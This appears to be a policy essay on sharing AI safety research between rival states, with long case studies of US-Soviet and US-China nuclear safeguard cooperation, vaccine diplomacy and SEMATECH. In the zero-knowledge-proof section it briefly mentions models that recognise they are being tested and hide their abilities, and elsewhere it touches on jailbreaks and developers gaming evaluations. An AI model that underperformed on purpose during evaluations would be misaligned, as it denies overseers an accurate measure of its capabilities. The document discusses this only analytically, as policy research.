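Developers could also misuse the questions. One could train its model to refuse exactly those questions and then announce that the model had passed. Another could use the questions to measure its progress towards a more dangerous model.

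Researchers have tried to avoid these dangers with substitute questions. In 2024 a large group from universities and companies published WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They removed the most sensitive material and asked about related knowledge, expecting that a model with the related knowledge would probably have the sensitive knowledge too. American and Chinese developers can both use the set without an agreement. But a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice in a laboratory, and published questions may be in a model's training data.

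Rivals could therefore discuss the trial's design fairly safely, and perhaps agree on what level of uplift should delay a release. Even allies would be unwise to share the marking scheme unless very few people had access to it.

### When does publication help defenders?

A published finding reaches criminals and terrorists as well as rival states. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publication helps people who want to misuse a technology more than it helps those who want to stop them.

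Attackers gain from a paper only if they can use it and would not have obtained the knowledge anyway. A leading intelligence agency may have made the discovery already, while an amateur may not understand it. Attackers with intermediate skill, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", gain the most. Who falls in that zone depends on what the researchers publish. A new idea helps skilled programmers who could not have thought of it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who cannot afford to train a model.

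Defenders also need to be able to turn the knowledge into an effective remedy and get it to everyone at risk. Software flaws do well by this standard because a maker can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Plans for enriching uranium do badly because a centrifuge design doesn't help anyone build a shelter. Publishing such plans in the 1960s would have made India and Pakistan better able to destroy each other's cities, with little benefit to their defenses.

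Some remedies spread slowly. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had done the right thing by the customs of his own field, but locks can't be fixed with a software update.

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse would often be harder to remedy than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals had recently imitated a chief executive's voice by phone to obtain money. Companies could tell staff to stop trusting familiar voices, but people have good reasons to rely on them. Software that detects artificial voices might require monitoring calls and would sometimes flag real people. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When researchers used a detector to filter fake news written by their own model, Grover, the articles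 that got through were harder to detect.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, which might still justify publication.

AI and software security have become more alike in some respects since 2020. AI models now find software flaws faster than many organisations can fix them, so defenders can no longer count on a fix in time. Some weaknesses in AI, however, are easy to fix, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can block a newly discovered jailbreak for all its users at once. It can't do this for an open-weight model that people have copied to their own computers, so publishing a jailbreak that works on both kinds of model may protect one company's users and leave another's exposed.

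Researchers often defend publication by saying that someone else would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe advise them to ask instead what decision they would want the whole field to make. This advice is reasonable in a community with shared rules, but an American laboratory can't assume that a Chinese one will follow them. If the Chinese laboratory publishes the same result a month later, the American laboratory's restraint will have achieved very little.

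Their account also covers only misuse, so it isn't enough to decide what rival states can share. A tool that repairs software quickly favours defenders by their standard, but it would also make China's military networks harder for American spies to enter, so an American official might withhold it.

### Which safety methods make models more capable?

There is good evidence of how much reinforcement learning from human feedback improves a model. OpenAI used the method in 2022 to train InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT was also more truthful and produced less toxic text. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3.

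But people may prefer an answer because it is clearer or more relevant, even if the model knows no more than before. OpenAI found that GPT-4's average score on a set of multiple-choice exams barely changed after this kind of training, from 73.7% to 74.0%. Anthropic had found in 2022 that the training lowered small models' scores on standard tests and slightly raised those of large ones.

The method therefore mainly made existing abilities easier to use. That is still a valuable spillover, because customers will pay for a model that does what they ask, and armies also want systems that follow instructions. But it differs from giving a rival new scientific or military knowledge, and critics of safety cooperation seldom make this distinction.

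Some other safety methods do very little to strengthen a rival that adopts them. In 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit laboratory, and the UK's AI Security Institute removed text related to biological threats from a model's training data. The model resisted later attempts to teach it the missing material much better than models with other safeguards did, and its general performance hardly changed. A rival that copied the method would make its model less dangerous without making it more capable. Sharing the filter itself requires more care, because software that recognises dangerous documents could also help someone collect them.

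Military use of open models is a better-documented danger than military use of safety research. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama model for military purposes. They trained the model, which they called ChatBIT, further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban once the weights were public.

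ChatBIT is weak evidence of a large military gain. The underlying model was small and already out of date, and Reuters found no proof that Chinese forces had used the system in operations. The Chinese military can also use good Chinese models now, so withholding American weights would deny it less than in 2023. The case still shows that a promise to use a shared model only for civilian purposes offers little protection. But the researchers started with a finished model, while a rival that receives only a protocol or a test still has to build a model itself.

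### How to share part of a finding

If a finding is useful for safety but would reveal too much to a rival, its owner can share only part of it, delay sharing it, or let a third party use it on the rival's behalf. These arrangements protect different things, and several would work better together.

A developer can publish a test but withhold its own results, so that rivals don't learn how close the developer is to a breakthrough. However, without those results, rivals have less reason to believe the test works and may not run it.

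Such exchanges have some support in both the US and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the November talks that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai called for reciprocal exchanges on incident reports, evaluation methods and red-teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses), according to the newsletter aisafetychina. Evaluations may therefore be politically easier to discuss than the ratings by Bucknall and colleagues suggest, especially if the talks keep to methods and avoid weapons.

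Staged release means giving a finding to more people, or in more detail, over time. OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model this way, in four sizes between February and November 2019, so that it could watch for misuse before publishing the largest. In August, two master's students at Brown University published their own version of the largest model to show that the delay was futile. A delay is most useful when someone uses it to prepare a defence, as software makers do when they write a fix. The GPT-2 delay gave researchers time to study the risks, but no fix could have ended machine-written propaganda.

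Rival states could also protect a lead by delaying publication. An American company could publish a training method once it had developed a better one, which would give up less of its advantage than publishing immediately. But if the method prevents accidents, everyone who uses a Chinese model will go without that protection in the meantime.

A neutral third party could hold a dangerous test and run it on both rivals' models, telling each developer only its own result. Neither side would see the other's questions or weights. But it would be hard to find a party that both trust. Its staff would know both sides' secrets, making it an attractive target for spies. Like any outside evaluator, it would also need permission to pass on warnings.

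Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a program while hiding the program and its data from the computer's owner. One side loads its test, the other loads its model, and only the score comes out. Early trials described by Bucknall and colleagues suggest such a system can keep test data private. But most of the necessary chips are American designs, and a Chinese developer might suspect that the American government had secret access to them.

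Some checks reveal even less than a score, because they answer only yes or no. One uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical demonstration that a statement is true that gives away nothing else. It could work as follows:

1. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of its model, a short code that would change if the weights did.
2. Both sides agree on a test and a passing score.
3. The developer runs the test and produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint passed.
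4. The rival checks the proof without seeing the weights or the exact score.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something, and a rival that can ask repeatedly will learn much more. If it can choose a new passing score each time, it can find a percentage score to within one point in seven questions. The parties would therefore need to agree on the questions in advance, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras on observation flights.

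The method is also hard to apply to frontier models, because producing a proof takes much more computing than running the test. The developer must see the questions unless it runs the test inside an enclave. A proof confirms only that the model passed, not that the test was any good. A model may recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats as a growing problem.

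### Would a safer rival deploy faster?

Safety research could make a rival more dangerous even if it doesn't help the rival build better models. RAND compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which let people drive faster. If China's AI were more reliable, China might use it in weapons and other critical systems where it would otherwise have hesitated. American officials similarly feared that Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness if it had permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised use.

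The objection is sound in principle, but its force depends on how much the rival's behaviour changes. If a safeguard halves the chance of an accident each time someone uses a system, accidents increase only if use more than doubles. A single accident could also be far worse if the rival moves the system from answering customers' questions to guiding missiles.

Economists have debated the same question about real seatbelts. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had responded to American car safety rules by taking more risks, which cancelled out the lives saved. But a 2003 study of American seatbelt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that greater seatbelt use had reduced deaths, and it found no significant sign that drivers had become more careless. This is only limited reassurance about states in a race, because drivers are not competing to arrive first.

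Withholding safety methods also does little good if a rival is willing to deploy its models without them. Chinese companies already release powerful open-weight models, even though users can remove the safeguards. If worry about accidents isn't holding a developer back, sharing a better safeguard is less likely to speed up its deployment and can prevent more accidents.

The objection also applies less to tests than to tools for controlling AI. A test that exposes a dangerous fault gives a developer a reason to delay a release, though a reassuring result may have the opposite effect. Developers who can reliably control AI agents, however, have a reason to use them more widely. The United States could therefore share a test for deception with more confidence than a system for controlling groups of autonomous agents, which Chinese commanders might adapt for drones they would otherwise consider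 too unreliable to use.

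## How did nuclear rivals share safety research?

In the early 1960s American engineers developed a lock that prevented soldiers from using a nuclear weapon without permission, and the United States told the Soviet Union about it. Safer Soviet weapons would also protect Americans, because an accidental explosion on either side might have started a war. The United States later refused such technology to China and Pakistan, but worked with Russian weapons scientists on more sophisticated safeguards.

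### How the safeguards work

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon. Troops can't arm the weapon until their superiors decide to use it and send them the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons in Europe, where allied forces had the aircraft and missiles to deliver them and only a few American guards to stop them from doing so. Early versions were electromechanical combination locks. Later ones take longer codes, disable the weapon after several wrong guesses, and are so deep inside it that a thief would have to take the weapon apart to bypass them.

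The lock doesn't prevent an explosion if a lorry carrying the weapon catches fire, so designers rely on other safety features. A weapon is one-point safe if detonating its conventional explosive at any single point would not cause a significant nuclear explosion. The American standard allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Designers can also use insensitive high explosives, which are much less likely to detonate in a fire or a crash. These are less powerful, so switching to them may mean redesigning the warhead and testing it again.

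### Why willingness may not be enough

In *Keep your enemies safer*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) tries to explain why the United States shared some of these safeguards and not others. Earlier explanations focused on whether a state wanted to help, given the political drawbacks and the danger of strengthening a rival. Ding argues that willingness is not enough when the technology is complex.

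Two engineers can discuss a simple lock without revealing much about the weapon it goes into, but to make a warhead survive a fire, they have to discuss how its explosives and electronics behave in the heat. Much of the more experienced engineer's knowledge is tacit, acquired by watching designs fail. The engineer who needs help must reveal enough of a secret design for the advice to be useful, while the one giving it must avoid describing their own. Ding thinks scientists can do this only if they have already built trust by working together on less sensitive subjects, and he tests the argument on four cases.

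| Recipient | Technology | Channel between scientists | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Basic locks | Little needed | Shared |
| China, 1990–99 | Complex safeguards | Exchanges that mostly kept away from weapons | Withheld |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Complex safeguards | Very little | Withheld |
| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex safeguards | Regular work between weapons laboratories | Shared |

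The United States could share the basic idea of coded locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union by talking about it. In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's senior lawyer, described the locks in a public speech, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. Soviet weapons later had coded locks too, though Soviet designers might have developed them anyway.

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and after the attacks of September 2001 American officials worried that terrorists might seize one. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters and night-vision goggles. The United States did not hand over permissive action links, because lawyers thought this would break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistani officials feared that an American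 device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

### Learning to detect nuclear tests

Long before the exchanges with Russia in Ding's last case, American and Soviet scientists worked together on the less sensitive question of whether anyone could conduct an underground nuclear test in secret. An explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, but it is shallower and usually produces weaker surface waves for its size. Seismologists can use these differences to tell the two apart if they have readings from enough places.

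In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva accepted a Swedish proposal to set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War. The group worked out how countries could pool their seismic readings. The two sides disagreed about whether such a system would be good enough to enforce a test ban, but their governments didn't ask the group to judge that. This allowed the group to keep working in the early 1980s, after talks on a ban had stopped.

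The group then tested its ideas in three trials. In 1984 dozens of countries spent two months exchanging basic measurements, such as when a seismic wave arrived and how strong it was, over the network used for weather reports. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings of the waves, which hold much more information. The third trial began in 1995 and became a prototype for the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which governments signed the following year. That system has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests.

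Detection has limits. The American government has accused China of very small tests that would violate the ban, but Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, treats the claim as unconfirmed. Despite thirty years of good technical work, the treaty has never entered into force, in part because the US Senate has not approved it and China has not ratified it.

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 dealt with a narrower dispute. An earlier treaty, from 1974, had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The suspicion rested partly on geology. Seismologists estimate an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, from its magnitude m with a formula of the form

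m = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where a and b depend on the rock. The old, hard rock under the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, carries waves better than the rock under Nevada, so the same explosion looks bigger from a distance. Suppose that b is 0.75 and that a is 0.35 higher in Kazakhstan. Someone who used the Nevada formula for a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons would then estimate it at about 440.

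To settle such arguments, each country let the other measure one of its explosions at close range. American and Soviet scientists did this in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The Americans preferred to use a cable buried near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. Both sides also took seismic readings, which they could then compare with the yield they had measured directly.

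Instruments so close to a bomb might also have picked up signals that revealed its design. The two governments agreed on equipment and procedures to prevent this, and they used the experience to write new inspection rules for the 1974 treaty. The rules allowed measurements at close range for tests planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The treaty took effect in December 1990, but the Soviet Union had already carried out its last test, so inspectors had few opportunities to use the rules.

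Private scientists had done some of the preparatory work. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, placed seismometers near the Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1987, it made the group turn off the instruments during explosions. Even so, the group had gained access to an area previously closed to Americans.

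### American and Russian weapons laboratories

The 1988 experiment also introduced American and Soviet weapons scientists to each other. Viktor Mikhailov, a leading Soviet participant, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992. Early that year, just after the Soviet Union broke up, the heads of the Russian weapons laboratories and their American counterparts visited each other. They began with basic physics, such as using explosives to create very strong magnetic fields. Hecker recommends starting this way because it builds trust before the scientists get to more sensitive subjects.

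Cooperation was urgent because Russian laboratories had run short of money and underpaid staff might sell nuclear material. From 1994 the American laboratories helped Russian institutes install fences, sensors and accounting systems to protect plutonium and enriched uranium. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement that let their experts exchange unclassified information on the safety and security of warheads themselves, the complex technology in Ding's last case.

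*Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) credits the laboratory exchanges and a larger American aid programme with reducing the dangers of scattered warheads, badly guarded material and underemployed weapons scientists. It's hard to say how much of the credit belongs to the scientists, because the United States was also paying for much of the work and nobody knows how many thefts would have happened without it.

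The exchanges gradually weakened as Russia recovered and needed less American money, and as its security services restricted visits to the laboratories. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the US Department of Energy suspended much of its scientific contact, and at the end of that year Russia refused most further American help with securing its nuclear material. In 2016 Russia suspended an agreement on nuclear research, citing American sanctions. Two decades of personal trust were evidently not enough to sustain the programme once the governments became hostile.

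### American and Chinese weapons laboratories

China's weapons scientists made contact with Los Alamos soon after the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979. The main go-between was Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai, who had a friend at Los Alamos from their time as young researchers in Copenhagen. In 1982 Yang arranged for Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director, to visit the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, where he collected rock samples. His hosts asked for help with permissive action links. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that officials in Washington told Agnew the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help. Their legal argument was weak because the treaty bans helping states without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964.

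Cooperation on civilian nuclear security was easier. From 1984, the American government trained Chinese specialists in safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material so that nobody can divert it to weapons unnoticed. By July 1994, five Chinese scientists had completed long visits to American laboratories, and Hecker says that they and their leader laid the foundations of China's safeguards system.

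The Americans also gained intelligence, so China had as much reason as the United States to question its visitors' motives. When a group from Los Alamos and the Department of Energy visited Lop Nur in 1990, three of its five members analyzed foreign intelligence, and Hecker thinks their hosts knew it. Yanliang Pan, writing in *The Foreign Service Journal*, reports that information on the rock and the depth of the tunnels later helped the United States estimate the yields of Chinese weapons more precisely.

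By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues had concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its weapons safe. Its warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive explosives. In October he led a delegation to China's main weapons laboratory, in Sichuan, where scientists were interested in collaborating on weapons safety as well as physics. That week, without telling their guests, the Chinese tested a device that Hui Zhang, a Harvard researcher, has since linked to a more advanced generation of warheads. China reported success with insensitive explosives only in its last test, in July 1996.

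The State Department had approved exchanges between the laboratories in July 1994 but limited them to safeguards and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A committee from six parts of the American government supervised the exchanges. Hecker says most of Washington worried about Chinese spying and China's possible links to nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and North Korea. As more civilian laboratories joined, the Americans lost the close ties they had built with the weapons scientists.

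Joint projects began in 1997. The most important was a week-long demonstration near Beijing in June 1998, where the two sides showed Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for protecting nuclear material. The programme had produced useful work on a subject that revealed little, but protecting nuclear material was a minor concern for the weapons laboratory. Its former director, Hu Side, later told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked in that area. He wanted to collaborate on basic science, partly because it would be a cheaper way for China to catch up.

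### The espionage accusations

In 1995 an informant gave the CIA evidence that China possessed secret information about American warheads, including the W88, which the US Navy puts on submarine missiles. A House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox said in a 1999 report that China had stolen designs from the US weapons laboratories. Brandt and Hecker write that the report also accused China of using the laboratory exchanges to gather intelligence. Newspapers connected the case to Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at Los Alamos. Prosecutors held him in solitary confinement but never charged him with spying. He pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker still calls Lee's breaches of security "egregious".

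A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had obtained secret warhead designs through espionage, which had probably speeded up its weapons programme. The informant appeared in 1995 and the joint programme held its first workshops in 1996, so the finding doesn't implicate the programme. Earlier visits are harder to rule out on dates alone, though Hecker says nobody has ever proved that the designs leaked from Los Alamos. The panel advised the government to assess the scientific contacts separately, since they might improve safety and help prevent the spread of weapons.

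Few in Congress took that advice. American officials strongly discouraged contact with Chinese weapons scientists, and China, which had made no accusations itself, broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years.

Hecker's account contains a better argument for caution than anything he quotes from the Cox report. He believes China was more interested in how Americans organised research than in particular secrets. After 1999 it rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines, with powerful computers, large experimental facilities and a graduate school to pass on tacit knowledge. Researchers who returned from American universities and laboratories brought back knowledge of how scientists there worked, including how they checked computer models against experiments. A visitor can learn such habits while working on something harmless, and no classification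 rule covers them. But most of those researchers had no connection to the laboratory exchanges, so ending the exchanges did little to stop this kind of learning.

### What remained after 1999

By 2003 relations between the governments had improved, and Hecker tried to revive the programme. China's General Qian Shaojun wanted a letter from the American government stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Bush administration officials would accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The general insisted on both words, because the accusations had led many Chinese people, including some of the scientists' relatives, to believe that the country's nuclear pioneers had stolen their achievements. Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration wrote the letter, although both favoured resuming the exchanges.

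Work continued with China's civilian institutes. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, the United States and China improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material that terrorists could have used in a "dirty bomb". A joint training centre for nuclear security opened near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes these improvements eventually reached all Chinese nuclear sites, including military ones. That is harder to support than his more cautious statement, in the same account, that Americans aren't sure how much the military sites adopted because they had lost direct contact.

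Hecker also moved to Stanford University and continued the discussions from there. From 2014 until the pandemic interrupted the work in 2020, his group held workshops on nuclear terrorism and North Korea with Chinese experts. According to Brandt and Hecker, they largely avoided disputes over intellectual property by discussing threats and what a security system needed to do, without designing the system.

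In 2018, the American government heavily restricted civilian nuclear exports to China. Pan says it was worried about technology theft and military use, with some reason. American prosecutors say Chinese hackers broke into the reactor company Westinghouse while it was negotiating a legal transfer of technology to China. The restrictions ended a plan by TerraPower, Bill Gates's reactor company, to build its first reactor in China.

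The two countries now discuss nuclear security mainly through Track II dialogues, in which experts talk without formally representing their governments. NTI, an American nonprofit, met with two Chinese organisations at the training centre outside Beijing on 28 and 29 July 2026 (NTI, 2026). The participants discussed the security of small reactors, attacks by states on civilian nuclear sites, and the use of AI to detect intruders. They identified opportunities for the governments to cooperate, but Thorpe, in a commentary for NTI, says the official channels are down. Such talks keep people in touch, but a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory assessment cited by Hecker found that earlier nuclear dialogues had improved understanding without leading to lasting policy changes.

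Hecker has also found signs of cooperation between Chinese and Russian weapons laboratories from 1992 onwards, much of it on science relevant to weapons. His colleagues suspected in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with permissive action links. If so, the American refusal had only a limited effect on China's weapons. But when the exchanges broke off in 1999, the United States lost one of its few sources of information about the Chinese programme.

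### Complexity or politics?

The four cases fit Ding's argument, but they also fit several others. Russia was the only recipient of complex technology, and its scientific ties were not all that set it apart from China and Pakistan. The Cold War had just ended, and Russia's nuclear material was in obvious danger. Russia was also the United States' technical equal. The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and the United States 1,054, compared with about 45 for China, so American scientists had less to lose by talking to Russian scientists than to Chinese ones. Pakistan was at a further disadvantage because the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't recognise it as a nuclear-weapon state.

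Comparing different kinds of help offered to the same country removes some of these differences. The United States gave Pakistan night-vision goggles but not weapon locks, and taught China to account for plutonium but not to build safer warheads. The political relationship was the same for both kinds of help, so something about the technology must have mattered. But the withheld technology was also more secret than what the United States shared, so officials might have refused to provide it even if it had been simple to explain.

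The channel also depends on politics. American and Chinese weapons scientists had known each other for over a decade by 1994, and many were eager to work on safety, but the State Department kept them from doing so. Ding could reply that they never had the chance to build the kind of cooperation his theory requires, though a critic could answer that the channel is then a result of political willingness, when the theory was meant to explain more than that.

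In 1989, the political scientist Richard Ullman revealed that the United States had secretly helped France with its nuclear weapons, including their safety, since the 1970s. To avoid describing American designs, officials used "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their plans and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Willing governments can therefore find ways to share complex knowledge while protecting their own secrets, though it's easier for an ally to reveal its plans than for a rival.

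The best test would be a pair of rivals with good relations and no scientific channel, or with bad relations and a strong one. The Group of Scientific Experts comes closest to the second case, since it kept working through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but seismic data are far less sensitive than warhead designs. The cases do support a modest version of Ding's claim, that scientific ties make complex help possible once governments want to give it. AI developers can download a safety test without knowing who wrote it, but if a method depends on tacit knowledge, their governments may need to let engineers work together before an emergency makes everyone willing to help.

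### Does technical help spread weapons?

There is also evidence that nuclear cooperation can do the harm its critics fear. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow examined the technical aid that the International Atomic Energy Agency gives its members for peaceful purposes. They found that states that received aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes making and reprocessing reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The explanation is that a country can use much of the same knowledge to produce material for a bomb.

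The aid may not have caused all of this difference. A government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with the fuel cycle, so some recipients might have started a weapons programme anyway. Statistical controls can't fully account for secret intentions. Nicholas Miller found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek weapons. He suggested that such programmes also attract attention and make a country more vulnerable to sanctions.

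Brown and Kaplow's result is a reason to be careful about what to share and with whom. It has little direct bearing on whether to share permissive action links with Russia or China, because both already had nuclear weapons. Locks and seismometers also don't help anyone enrich uranium. The danger in those cases was that a rival would improve its existing arsenal, which a count of new weapons programmes would not capture.

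In China's case, cooperation may even have slowed the spread of weapons. In the early 1990s China was giving nuclear help to Pakistan and Iran, and its export controls were weak. Pan credits American diplomacy with persuading China to stop supplying nuclear technology outside international safeguards. The inducements included access to American reactors, and American experts helped China write and enforce its export rules. China has since used that system to threaten to restrict the rare earths that American industry needs, a use its advisers did not intend.

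## When have other joint research programmes between competitors worked?

Nuclear weapons are among governments' most secret technologies, so the exchanges between weapons laboratories may make joint research look harder than it usually is. Rival countries and companies have also worked together on vaccines, computer chips, clean energy and nuclear fusion. Their results range from the eradication of smallpox to a fusion reactor still unfinished four decades after Soviet and American leaders first discussed it.

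### Polio and smallpox

In 1956 Albert Sabin, a virologist in Cincinnati, had a promising oral polio vaccine made from live, weakened virus. It was getting hard to test in the United States because millions of children there had already received Jonas Salk's injected vaccine. The Soviet Union had a growing polio problem and many unvaccinated children. *Russian–United States vaccine science diplomacy* (Hotez, 2017) describes how the two governments helped Sabin meet the Soviet virologists Mikhail Chumakov and Anatoli Smorodintsev. They visited his laboratory, accompanied by a suspected KGB agent, and he went to Moscow the same year. Within two years he had sent them his virus strains.

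Sabin took no patent and gave Chumakov everything he needed to make the vaccine, according to TheArticle's *The vaccine and the Iron Curtain*. Chumakov produced it in his own laboratory and later exported it to more than 60 countries. The two sides had no patent rights to dispute, and American companies lost few customers because they sold little in the Soviet Union.

The main obstacle was the Soviet health minister, who opposed large trials. Chumakov bypassed him and appealed to the Kremlin, where Anastas Mikoyan, a member of the Politburo, is said to have helped. Newsday also credits an exchange agreement that the two governments signed in 1958. The agreement may have protected the work, but it can't have started it, because the first visits took place two years earlier.

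The Soviet Union tested the polio vaccine on 10 million children and then gave it to as many as 100 million people under 20, according to Hotez's *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2014). Other counts are lower, such as TheArticle's figure of 16.5 million children. The trials had no placebo group, and many American scientists distrusted Soviet statistics. A representative of the World Health Organization (WHO) therefore examined the trials and confirmed that the vaccine was safe and prevented polio.

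An oral vaccine would probably have come into use without this collaboration, but later. Other researchers were testing live vaccines elsewhere, and Salk's injected vaccine had already cut American cases from about 29,000 in 1955 to under 6,000 in 1957. Sabin's vaccine was cheaper and easier to give, which mattered most in poor countries. However, its weakened virus occasionally regains the ability to paralyse and still causes outbreaks where few people are vaccinated, a drawback that Hotez leaves out of his account of the vaccine's success.

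Smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to *40 Years without Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease at home by 1936 but had to keep vaccinating because travellers could bring it back. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide. The Soviet Union produced hundreds of millions of doses of freeze-dried vaccine, which survives in hot countries without refrigeration. An American, Donald Henderson, led the campaign, and the last natural case occurred in 1977.

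From 1967 the smallpox eradication campaign cost about $300 million, two thirds of which came from countries where the disease was still spreading. Its results were easy to check because smallpox causes a distinctive rash, and international commissions searched for remaining cases before the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

The Soviet method of preserving the vaccine, which Hotez calls a key to the campaign, was similar to one the British scientist Leslie Collier had published in 1955. The Soviet supply of vaccine would have been harder to replace, as would the political support of a country that had boycotted the WHO until the year before Zhdanov's proposal. Political support and money weren't enough on their own, though. The WHO launched a campaign against malaria in 1955 with strong American backing, but gave up the goal of worldwide eradication in 1969. Malaria was harder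 to eradicate because mosquitoes spread it and became resistant to insecticides, and there was no vaccine.

The Soviet Union also secretly produced smallpox virus as a weapon by the ton, according to Ken Alibek, a senior official in its biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992. Eradication made such a weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating. A review of the research alone would have missed this danger, because the shared vaccine hadn't taught Soviet scientists how to make the weapon.

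### SEMATECH

In the 1980s Japanese companies were taking much of the world chip market from American ones. In 1987 fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, responded by setting up a joint research organisation called SEMATECH. Its budget was about $200 million a year, just under half of it from the Defense Department. Congress had relaxed antitrust law for joint research in 1984.

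SEMATECH's members shared research on how to make chips but kept their chip designs private. SEMATECH could not design or sell chips itself. It tested manufacturing equipment, studied the causes of defects and later paid equipment makers to improve their machines. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to give usable results within one to three years, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*.

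More than half of SEMATECH's 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies for 6 to 30 months. Executives told government auditors that the technology spread most easily through personal contact, as one would expect if much of it was tacit knowledge. At first, members had exclusive use of the results for two years, after which other American companies could license them cheaply. Equipment makers also had to wait a year before selling non-members any machines developed with SEMATECH's help. After complaints from equipment makers and non-members, SEMATECH suspended the waiting period in 1991, and it later dropped the exclusive licences too.

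Each SEMATECH member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million would have paid 5%, and one with sales of $5 billion only 0.3%. Smaller companies complained about this and about sending their best engineers to Texas for a year. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, objecting that SEMATECH was giving grants to equipment makers instead of developing better ways to make chips.

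Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, estimated how membership affected research spending. Members might spend more, because the others would help pay for work that benefited them all, or less, because they no longer had to repeat each other's experiments. The study followed 71 companies, six of them members, from 1970 to 1993. It compared changes in the share of sales that members and non-members spent on research, allowing for each company's usual spending, its age and conditions in each year.

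Members spent about 1.4 percentage points less of their sales on research than they otherwise would have, even counting their fees. This comes to roughly $300 million a year, based on 1991 sales of $20.7 billion. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the companies were getting the same knowledge for less money. If so, the companies had a good reason to share research even without a subsidy. The study found no clear effect on productivity.

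Flamm and Wang later reran the analysis in *SEMATECH Revisited* and found serious errors. The original article had swapped the results for two measures. It also reported one estimate as a fall of about one percentage point, but Flamm and Wang found a fall of only about a hundredth of a point in the same data. They did reproduce another estimate, a fall of 1.5 points, which gave large companies more weight. The sample also included 12 companies that didn't make chips. When Flamm and Wang added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, the estimates became very imprecise. They still thought SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' spending somewhat.

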